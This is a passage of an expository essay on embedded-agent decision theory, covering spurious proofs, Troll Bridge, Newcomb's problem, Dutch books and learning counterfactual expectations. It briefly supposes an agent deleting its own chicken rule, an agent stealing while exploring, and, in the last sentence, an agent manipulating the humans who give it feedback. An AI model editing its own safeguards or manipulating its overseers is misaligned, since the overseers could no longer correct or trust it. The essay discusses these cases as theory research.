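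A structural causal model may avoid the difficulty, because do(a) replaces the equation for the action, but someone has to decide which part of the world that equation describes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate description of a computer would contain transistors, not a single variable for its action. Replacing one equation can also break a logical connection, such as the one between two copies of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If each copy treats the other's probability of cooperating as a fixed number p, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would have got 2 if their shared program had cooperated. Many decision theorists still consider defecting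 rational here, because neither copy's action causes the other's.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent could account for such connections by using proofs to work out the consequences of its actions. If it knows its own code and the world's code, it can look for proofs of statements such as "if my program outputs a, the world's program outputs y". Such a proof covers every copy of the agent.

Suppose there is a $5 bill and a $10 bill on a table. The agent can take one of them and cares only about the money. Its program is as follows:

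1. Search for a long time through proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also describe what programs do.
2. On finding a proof that taking the 5 yields more than taking the 10, take the 5.
3. If the search finds no such proof, take the 10.

If the search is long enough, it succeeds, and the agent takes the 5 instead of the 10.

One reason this reasoning goes wrong is the meaning of "if" in formal logic. "If P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose an agent can take either 5 or 10, and it takes the 5. Since "it takes the 10" is false, "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true, and so is "if it takes the 10, it gets a million".

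The other reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let S be any statement. Löb's theorem says that if there is a proof of "if S is provable, then S is true", there is also a proof of S. In symbols, with □ for "is provable":

□(□S → S) → □S

Löb's theorem implies that we can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when S is itself provable. This is surprising because proofs are supposed to establish truths, so we might expect to be able to prove the statement for every S. Suppose S is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, proving that it is true if provable means proving that it is not provable, and therefore that the axioms are consistent. By Löb's theorem, 0 = 1 would then be provable. So no consistent system of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency.

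Now let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof that the 5 yields more, and the agent takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. This conclusion follows from the code alone, so it is itself provable.
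5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Every step is valid and S is true, but its second half is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent expects 5 and gets 5, so the outcome doesn't expose the mistake. More thinking doesn't help either, since an agent that stopped searching before it found the proof would have taken the 10.

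The circularity can also arise when the search is limited to proofs of a certain length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs. In this case, the circularity helps two copies of a program cooperate. Each copy cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, and both find one once the length limit is high enough.

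The agent in the example seems rigged to take the 5, because it searches only for reasons to do so. Demski and Garrabrant admit this and consider a fairer agent that starts with the shortest proofs and accepts the first values it finds for both actions. This agent takes the 10, because the proofs of the true values are very short. But if someone makes the world's code more complicated without changing what it does, those proofs get longer. The spurious proofs hardly get longer, so the agent may find them first.

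Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out when this happens. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, the proposal behind these proof-searching agents. For each action, the agent in this model tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that is provable. Suppose it tests 5 first for taking the 5, and 0 first for taking the 10. If there were a proof that it will not take the 10, every claim about what taking the 10 yields would be provable. The agent would then record 0 for the 10 and take the 5, which would make the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

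Suppose instead that the agent starts with a value of 10 for both actions. A proof that it will not take the 10 would lead it to record 10 for that action and take it, making the proof's conclusion false. If the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent takes the 10.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid and then acts on it. A malicious helper can still mislead this agent by giving it a valid proof.

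A contradiction can also make an untaken action look too good. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High would yield 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably never outputs Medium, assuming that it does leads to a contradiction, from which one can prove that it gets 3. Someone using proofs to find the program's best option might therefore pick Medium.

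### Dividing by zero

Probabilities lead to a similar difficulty. An agent's conditional expectation for an action is the value it expects on learning that it takes that action. It depends on probabilities of the form

P(y | a) = P(y and a) ÷ P(a)

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, both numbers on the right are zero for the 10, and 0 ÷ 0 is undefined. Standard Bayesian theory makes this hard to avoid because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows, so an agent that knows its own code is certain of its own action.

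No real machine can be completely certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This small doubt makes the division possible, but the result can still be absurd. In an example adapted from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent takes the 5 unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens one time in a million and reduces its payoff by 100. Taking the 10 would be evidence that the agent is damaged, so its conditional expectation is 10 − 100 = −90 for the 10, compared with 5 for the 5. It therefore takes the 5 whenever it is undamaged. The damage is a confounder, and the agent's own reasoning maintains the confounding by ensuring that only damage ever leads it to take the 10.

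People can have equally strange thoughts about options they reject. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think they would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski, in a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), explains that this does no harm because the person is taking the better bill anyway. The formal agent's absurd belief, by contrast, is about the better bill. *Embedded Agency* uses the problem to show that we lack a theory of something people do easily, not to predict that intelligent machines will take the smaller bill.

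### Two repairs

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev described a repair that he developed with Vladimir Nesov and calls "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some action. If there is, it takes that action immediately.

To see why the rule works, suppose there were a proof that taking the 10 yields 0. The world's code also provides a proof that taking the 10 yields 10. Since it cannot yield both, the two proofs together would show that the agent will not take the 10. The rule would then make the agent take it, so the axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms prove only truths, there is no proof that taking the 10 yields 0, and the agent finds only the correct values, even though the rule never comes into effect.

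To check all possible proofs, the agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any statement is provable. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent is undermining its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. But in Benson-Tilsen's model, the only search order that guarantees the best action is to test the highest possible payoff first, which has the same effect as the rule.

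The other fix is to have the agent explore at random with a small probability, so that no action has probability zero. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem many times will sometimes take the 10 and see that it gets 10. It must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Exploring can also lead the agent into traps, which are situations it cannot recover from.

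Even without traps, an action may have different results when an agent tries it as an experiment than when the agent has settled on it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its code. If the agent steals only when exploring, the interviewer may overlook the tiny chance of theft and hire it. The agent can then explore by stealing and find that it is profitable. But if it concludes that it should steal whenever it can, the interviewer will see this in its code and not hire it.

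In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes a game in which an agent's experiments mislead it. The agent and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices match. The opponent knows the agent's probabilities but not its choice, and picks whichever side the agent is less likely to pick. Suppose the agent plays tails 99% of the time and explores heads 1% of the time. The opponent plays heads, so the agent loses whenever it plays tails and wins whenever it plays heads. Its records correctly show a 100% success rate for heads, but if it switches to playing heads 99% of the time, the opponent switches to tails, and the agent wins only 1% of the time.

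### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem called Troll Bridge, in which the chicken rule itself causes an agent to choose badly. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth +10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

The agent gives probability 1 to anything provable and probability 0 to anything it can refute. It chooses by these rules:

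- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, and if its probability of staying is 0, it stays. This is the chicken rule for probabilities.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are equal.

To the troll, a bad reason for crossing is that the probability of crossing was 0. An agent with sound axioms never crosses for that reason, so if it crossed because crossing looked better, it would be safe and get +10.

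Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason like this:

1. Suppose T is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Since T is provable, the agent was certain of it. Its conditional expectation for crossing, if it had one, was −10, compared with 0 for staying.
4. So it did not cross because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0.
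5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if T is provable, then T is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, T is provable.
8. The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays.

The agent can't prove that its axioms are sound, so some doubt about the bridge would be reasonable. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 points. It should cross as long as it thinks the chance is below 50%. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it would refuse to cross even if an explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

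*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* presents a purely mathematical form of the problem. One action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while the other always yields 5. The agent takes the risky action only if it can prove that doing so yields 10. Playing safe is understandable here, because the agent cannot prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The agent at the bridge can weigh risks, so the lack of a proof does not excuse its caution.

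Exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts exploring as a bad reason to cross. An agent that learns from both experience and proofs might cross safely many times, then discover the argument above and never cross again.

An agent deciding whether to cross the bridge needs to know what crossing would lead to, but this agent treats crossing as evidence that its own logic has failed. That inference would be right for someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge, and they would be right to expect an explosion. A chess player who considers an odd-looking move should work out the replies to it, without assuming that anyone who made the move must have gone mad and would play the rest of the game badly.

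### Why this is worse than an unlucky prior

A pessimistic prior can also keep an agent off a safe bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski compares Troll Bridge with an ordinary reinforcement learning program that does not reason logically and faces a troll that punishes only exploration. If the program initially expects the bridge to be dangerous, it crosses only when exploring, and each explosion confirms that expectation. If it initially expects the bridge to be safe, it crosses by choice and is rewarded every time. The outcome depends on the prior, as it did for the agent with two arms. In Troll Bridge, a valid proof leads the agent to refuse to cross whatever its prior.

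Demski adds that a failure counts as bad reasoning only if the agent could have avoided it. If the troll punished everyone who crossed without a record of earlier safe crossings, no agent could build such a record. Every agent would fail, but none would be reasoning badly. In the original problem, by contrast, the agent could cross safely.

An agent that is a little careless about logic might avoid this problem, because it might not be fully certain of T even after finding a proof. Demski considers this solution unprincipled, since improving the agent's reasoning would then make its decisions worse.

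### Supposing an action as learning that one takes it

Demski attributes the problem to what he calls the inferential theory of counterfactuals. In this theory, an agent predicts an action's outcome by temporarily adding "I take this action" to what it knows and drawing conclusions. A Bayesian agent does this by using the conditional expectation, and an agent that searches for proofs does it by treating the action as an extra axiom. Almost any version of the theory gives the wrong answer at Troll Bridge, because "if I cross, I get −10" and "I cross" together imply "I get −10". Demski concludes that the theory is probably wrong.

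Jessica Taylor reached a similar method from a different starting point. Her paper *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) describes counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it makes. Before choosing, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so several actions are possible as far as it can tell. It can work out what must follow if it takes each one, and choose on that basis.

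This view avoids describing an impossible world, but it makes decisions hard to judge. Suppose a slow program is still choosing between the 5 and the 10, and a faster program has already calculated that the slow one will take the 5. The statement "if I take the 10, I get 10" is informative for the slow program. But the faster program has ruled out that choice, so for it every statement about what follows from taking the 10 is trivially true. It therefore cannot identify the slow program's choice as a mistake. Taylor also acknowledges that an agent may become certain of its action too early, which brings back the spurious proofs.

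Taylor has since come to prefer an approach in which an agent that acted differently would have different code, and so would have seen different code when it looked. A proof that the actual code takes the 5 then has no bearing on what happens if the agent takes the 10. In the comments, Demski objects that a world in which the agent has different code could differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A version that goes right anyway might be most likely to exist in a world where going right yields 100, but that would be a poor reason to go right in the actual world. Taylor replies that it would be even stranger for the same code to produce a different output, but agrees that the theory is not yet worked out.

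### Counterfactual expectations as separate beliefs

The other theory Demski discusses, the subjective theory, treats a counterfactual expectation (the value an agent expects it would get if it took an action) as a separate kind of belief that need not follow from the agent's other beliefs. Demski compares this with probability theory, which requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1 but doesn't determine what the probability of rain should be.

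In the most permissive version, the agent has beliefs of the form C(y | a), meaning that y would happen if it took action a. They must obey one rule:

if C(y | a) is true and the agent takes a, then y happens

The agent can therefore test a counterfactual belief about an action by taking that action. It chooses the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, which can include the value of what it would learn. It uses no chicken rule or forced exploration.

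This blocks the Troll Bridge argument at step 4. If T were provable, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would be −10, but its counterfactual expectation could still be +10. It might then have crossed for a good reason, that crossing looked better, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Step 6 no longer follows, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof of T, the conditional expectation can also be +10, so the two expectations need to differ only under the supposition that T is provable.

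The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that this would punish every agent that does not decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do decide that way will not cross anyway. No agent could then get across, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

The subjective theory allows an agent to have sensible counterfactual expectations, but it does not explain where they would come from. Demski also uses a betting argument to claim that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree. He therefore wants further rules that would bring them together through learning without requiring them to be equal at every moment, but he had not found such rules when he wrote the essay. The single rule above is too weak even for the five-and-ten problem, because an agent can follow it while believing that it would get nothing if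 it took the 10 and taking the 5 every time.

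## Can an agent learn the right counterfactual expectations?

Demski hoped to find rules under which learning corrects an agent's counterfactual expectations, but in some problems people disagree about what the correct expectation is. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box, or both. A very accurate predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

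*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) sets out the two usual lines of reasoning about Newcomb's problem. Under causal decision theory, the agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Under evidential decision theory, the agent reasons that it can expect about $1,000,000 if it takes only the opaque box, because the being almost certainly foresaw that choice, and about $1,000 if it takes both.

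Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. They write the two methods as formulas that differ in a single term. Let s be a fact the agent cannot see, such as whether the opaque box is full:

causal expectation of a = sum over s of P(s) × (value of a if s holds)

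conditional expectation of a = sum over s of P(s | a) × (value of a if s holds)

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory forms its counterfactual expectations without treating its own choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains. Suppose the transparent box contains $1, the opaque box contains $10 or nothing, the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

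| Choice | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Causal expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Both boxes | 11 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

If the agent becomes more confident that the box is full, both causal expectations rise by the same amount, so the causal expectation for taking both boxes is always higher by 1. The conditional expectation is higher for taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%.

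Conditional expectations can also make the worse action look better, as they did for the clinic's two treatments. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Suppose that 20% of people have it, that infection lowers a person's utility by 10, and that petting a kitten raises it by 1. Infected people pet kittens 80% of the time and others 40%. Petting does not cause infection, yet the conditional expectation is −2.3 for petting and −0.8 for not petting. The causal expectation is −1 for petting and −2 for not petting, so petting is the better choice.

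The conflict over the kitten disappears if the parasite affects the agent's choice only through its attraction to the kitten, and the agent can observe how strong that attraction is. Petting the kitten then gives the agent no further evidence about whether it is infected. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresaw the choice itself, the conflict remains even when the agent notices its own inclination.

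### A sure loss for an agent whose expectations differ

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski claims that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. The following example uses the $1 and $10 boxes and a perfect predictor.

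Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it will take one box. Its counterfactual expectation for taking one box is 0.2 × $10 = $2, because this calculation holds the prediction fixed. Its conditional expectation is $10.

1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers the agent a ticket for $1. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays whatever is in it minus $2, so the agent would owe $2 if the box were empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket is void.
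2. The agent values the ticket at 0.2 × (10 − 2) = $1.60 and buys it.
3. As part of the choice itself, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 50 cents.
4. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it took one box, it would expect to find $2, so the ticket would be worth 2 − 2 = 0. If it took both, the ticket would be void. Either way, 50 cents is better, so it sells.

The agent has lost 50 cents whichever boxes it takes. It learned nothing between the two trades, and the bookmaker used no information that the agent lacked.

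The argument works only if the agent gives the action a positive probability. An agent that was certain to take both boxes would pay nothing for the ticket. If the probability of taking one box were 1%, the matching ticket would be worth just under 10 cents, so the possible loss shrinks as the action becomes less likely. The bookmaker must also be able to offer bets before the choice without changing how likely each action is.

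One objection is that an agent that knows how it makes decisions will know what it is about to do. Its two expectations would then have to agree only for the action it takes, and they already agree for taking both boxes. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument, Demski accepts that it does not apply to actions with zero probability. But an agent with limited computing power often can't work out its choice before making it.

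A commenter there objected that a bet can change the choice it is about. Suppose going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray that damages the agent lowers the payoff by 1,000. As in the earlier cosmic-ray example, going right is a sign of damage, so its conditional expectation is −1,010, but its counterfactual expectation is −10. If a bookmaker offers the agent 12 for going right undamaged, going right becomes the better choice. It is then no longer evidence of damage, so the two expectations become equal.

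Demski replied that the bets can be too small to affect the choice. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the agent will pay a millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if the agent is damaged and goes right. While choosing to go left, it will sell the ticket back for a tenth of that price. This reply is weaker than the main argument. If the agent goes right only when damaged, the ticket insures it against damage, so an agent that remembers while choosing that a ray might override its decision has a reason to keep the ticket. The Dutch book is most convincing when the agent is really unsure what it will decide.

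### Can causal decision theory avoid the loss?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a similar Dutch book. Pressing a button costs $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw it and earns $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that presses the button and makes the bet loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was. Ahmed argued that causal decision theory requires an agent to do both if it thinks the predictor probably expected it to press.

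Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that the agent's beliefs about its own choice should change as it deliberates. Once it leans towards not pressing, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this. It then expects to gain 50 cents by not pressing and to lose 50 cents by pressing, so it has no reason to change its mind. This defence assumes that the agent picks the best choice if several are stable in this way. Schwarz grants that more permissive versions of causal decision theory may still allow the loss.

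In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, no single choice is stable. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box always contains money, so the buyer must think one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing it. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so a causal decision theorist buys it. But whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing money, so he loses 25 cents on average. If he settles on one box, the other looks better, and if he settles on buying nothing, both look worth buying.

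Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a sure loss by adding an earlier offer. The day before, the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects to buy a box the next day and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both offers.

A buyer could avoid the loss by being unpredictable, but only if he were completely unpredictable. If the seller were right only 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. One box would still seem to be worth at least $1.05, but would really be worth about $0.95. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly. Tossing a coin would help, but a seller who can see the buyer toss it could respond by emptying both boxes.

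A Dutch book shows that two expectations conflict, but not which one is wrong. In the kitten example, the agent would change its conditional expectation if it understood its own motives better. In Newcomb's problem, Demski thinks the agent should instead change its counterfactual expectation, so that it expects 10 from taking one box and 1 from taking both.

### Why experience may not correct the expectation

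Suppose the agent plays the game with the $1 and $10 boxes many times against a perfect predictor. Let p be its probability, just before a choice, that it will take one box. It considers two hypotheses:

- The prediction is fixed, whatever the agent does. Taking one box yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 1 + 10p.
- The prediction moves with the choice. Taking one box yields 10, and taking both yields 1.

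In Demski's example, the agent gets its expectations from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by treating them as prices in a market. Simple betting programs called traders buy and sell contracts on the statements. Traders that predict well become richer and gain more influence on prices. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

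If the agent is almost sure to take both boxes, p is close to zero and both hypotheses predict a reward of about 1 for taking both. Their predictions differ only for taking one box, so the agent learns nothing from the round.

Now suppose p is 0.5 and the agent takes one box and receives 10. The second hypothesis predicted this, while the first predicted 5. But the agent also revises its estimate for the action it did not take. It has seen that the opaque box was full, and it mostly believes the first hypothesis, so it concludes that taking both boxes would have yielded 11. The agent cannot replay the round, so no later evidence can refute this estimate.

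This protects the first hypothesis from traders that rely on a more accurate one. Suppose the one-box contract starts at a price of 5 and the two-box contract at 6, as the first hypothesis implies. A trader that relies on the second hypothesis buys the one-box contract and sells the two-box contract.

| The agent takes | Gain on the contract bought at 5 | Gain on the contract sold at 6 | Total | Total if bets on the untaken action are refunded |
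|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 5 (now worth 10) | −5 (now worth 11) | 0 | 5 |
| Both boxes | −5 (now worth 0) | 5 (now worth 1) | 0 | 5 |

The trader correctly predicts the reward in every round but always makes zero profit. Demski suspects that no such trader can do better, though he leaves open whether a cleverer strategy exists.

Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief as reasonable. The agent might think that the predictor rewards experiments, so taking one box yields 10 when done to learn something but nothing when done for the money. No experiment could test this belief. Demski agrees that learning is impossible in such a world, but he does not think this justifies a learning rule that protects the first hypothesis in every world. An agent should be able to find out which of two bills is worth more by trying both.

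### Bets that are refunded

The last column of the table shows the results for conditional bets, which are refunded if their condition turns out false. A bet on the result of taking both boxes is therefore refunded when the agent takes one. The trader that relies on the second hypothesis then earns 5 in either case. It gains influence, the price for taking both boxes falls towards 1, and the agent learns to take one box.

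The usual way to construct a conditional bet recreates the Troll Bridge problem, in which a proof that crossing would be disastrous stops the agent from ever crossing. A bet on getting +10 if the agent crosses combines two ordinary bets. One pays if the agent crosses and gets +10, and the other returns the stake if the agent stays. Once there is a proof that crossing yields −10, the first bet is worthless, so the price of the combination falls to zero.

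Demski therefore wanted conditional bets to be basic contracts rather than combinations of other contracts. Their prices would depend on what happened when the agent took the action, so if crossing never led to an explosion, the price for a safe crossing could stay high despite a proof to the contrary. He had not worked out how to construct such contracts. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because if it never took an action, it would refund every bet conditional on that action and the price could be anything.

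### Training traders on the action taken

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a way to build something like a refund into a logical inductor. In each round:

1. The agent gives every trader a possible action as input, and each trader replies with the bets it would make if the agent took that action.
2. The algorithm uses these bets to set prices for that action. It does the same for every other action, so each action has its own set of probabilities.
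3. The agent calculates the expected value of each action from that action's prices and takes the best one.
4. The algorithm adjusts each trader's budget using only the bets it made for the action taken.

If the agent takes one box and receives 10, a trader that predicted 10 for one box gains. The estimate of 11 for taking both does not affect any trader's gains or losses, so nobody has to decide what taking both would have yielded.

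Benson-Tilsen offers this scheme as a baseline, but expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals anyway. For example, in the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, suppose a rich trader predicts that taking the $5 will yield 5 and taking the $10 will yield 0. The agent takes the $5, and the trader is right about that bill. It loses nothing on its prediction about the $10, in this round or any later one. A trader that can prove the agent will take the $5 can safely predict anything about the $10. The scheme can correct these predictions only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

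### Making hypotheses pay for their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without rewards for untaken actions altogether. Their theory gives such rewards no value, so an agent cannot be right or wrong about them. Each hypothesis instead recommends an action and promises a reward for it, and the hypotheses compete in an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth.
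2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder.
3. The winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

In the game with the boxes, a hypothesis that recommends taking both and promises 11 pays 11 and receives 1, so it loses 10. One that recommends taking one box and promises 10 breaks even every time. The belief that taking both would yield 11 couldn't be tested as a claim about past rounds, but here it is a promise about the next round, and the agent tests it by taking both. The allowances shrink over time, so these tests become rarer and the agent takes one box in almost every round.

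Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent can easily identify an action that yields at least a certain reward every time it takes that action, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high.

They also explain why they do not judge an agent by its regret. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that chooses A gets 0.5 when B would have paid 1, and an agent that chooses B gets nothing when A would have paid 0.5. Every deterministic agent therefore has regret, but the auction leads the agent to choose A and get 0.5 each time.

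The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the theory covers only the reward in the current round. An agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, which would be fatal if the action the hypothesis recommends were a trap. When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, but the theory does not guarantee that they will.

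### What trial and error teaches

Ordinary reinforcement learning programs also learn only from the rewards they receive. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies programs that learn a value for each action, mostly take the one with the highest value, and sometimes explore. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor knows how likely the program is to take each action, but not which one it will take in a given round.

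Suppose the program takes one box 90% of the time. The opaque box is then full 90% of the time, so taking one box yields 9 on average and taking both yields 14. Taking both yields 5 more on average whatever the program's current probabilities are, so the program ends up always taking both. It then gets 5 each time, although it would get 10 if it always took one.

Bell and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. If such a program settles on a policy, every action it takes must be the best available, given that it follows that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. The result assumes that the program's values become accurate, which usually requires it to keep exploring. The policy can still be poor even if the values are correct, as in Garrabrant's game of heads and tails.

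If the predictor instead foresaw every action with the same accuracy, including exploratory ones, the reward would depend only on the action. A program that tried both options would then learn to take one box. What a program learns by experimenting therefore depends on whether the predictor foresees its exploratory actions.

Self-driving cars may face a practical version of this problem. If a car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which to expect, careful driving may well work better. Once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front more often, which makes careful driving slower and reduces its safety benefit.

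Some programs never settle on a policy. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts you will be in. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that always has one favourite action and explores less and less can't converge to this policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is 10 times the reward for winning, programs of this kind kept switching moves in longer and longer cycles. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, some programs do learn the best policy, which is to play each move a third of the time.

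### What a guarantee would require

Demski lists three conditions that a proof would probably need in order to show that an agent's counterfactual expectations become accurate, if its beliefs obey only the permissive rule that he started from:

- There are no traps, or at least the agent is confident that there are none, so that it is willing to explore.
- The agent gets enough feedback about how good the results of its actions are.
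- The environment is not like Newcomb's problem, because experiments alone cannot rule out a hypothesis in which the rewards depend on the choice itself.

These are conjectures, not theorems. He expects that a version based on conditional bets could do without the third condition.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis about the environment be a set of probability distributions, with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case across the set. In a comment on Demski's essay, Kosoy says that the absence of traps is clearly sufficient for such an agent to learn. In the simplest case, time is divided into episodes, nothing carries over from one to the next, and the agent can try a finite list of hypotheses one after another.

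*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working agent of this kind. The agent assigns values to whole policies instead of single actions, so it can account for the predictor's response to its policy. With boxes of $1 and $10, it took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both when it was lower, which is the best policy in each case. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it could calculate the right expectations without having to learn them.

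Another of their experiments tested what such an agent does when there may be a severe penalty. One of two arms pays 1 with 70% probability, and the other pays 1 with 30% probability. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also carries a chance of losing 1,000. The agent assigned no particular probability to being in a risky world and instead considered the worst case. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that initially gave a risky world a 1% probability and always chose the arm that looked best.

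| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When the Bayesian agent's prior was correct for the mostly risky worlds, it did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret equaled that of choosing the worse arm 99 times. It avoided the danger but did not learn that the better arm was usually safe.

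### Asking people about untaken actions

Demski notes that a theorem by Eisenstat relies on feedback about actions the agent has not taken, which a human supervisor could provide. The supervisor could tell the agent that taking the $10 bill would have yielded $10, correcting its belief without it ever taking the bill. A supervisor who knows where the traps are could also warn the agent about actions it should never test.

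People cannot comment on every alternative to every decision, so Demski suggests that they concentrate on counterfactual expectations that look very wrong. The form of the feedback also matters, because people are not very good at giving numerical rewards and are even worse at judging the total value of everything that might follow from an action. They might find it easier to set limits, for example by pointing out that an action's value cannot be high because it would destroy something valuable. Saying whether they approve of an action is easier still, but an agent that learns only from approval makes less use of its own world model and planning.

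Human feedback cannot settle what the right expectation is if people disagree about it. In Newcomb's problem, a supervisor who thinks the prediction is fixed will tell an agent that took one box and received 10 that it would have got 11 by taking both. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score that an overseer assigns based on an action's expected value. Two decision theories then affect what the agent does, the one it uses to maximise its score and the one the overseer uses to calculate that score. Which of them describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

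Demski's proposal also mostly assumes that the feedback is uncorrupted. He does not expect the proposal to stop an agent from manipulating the people who give the feedback.
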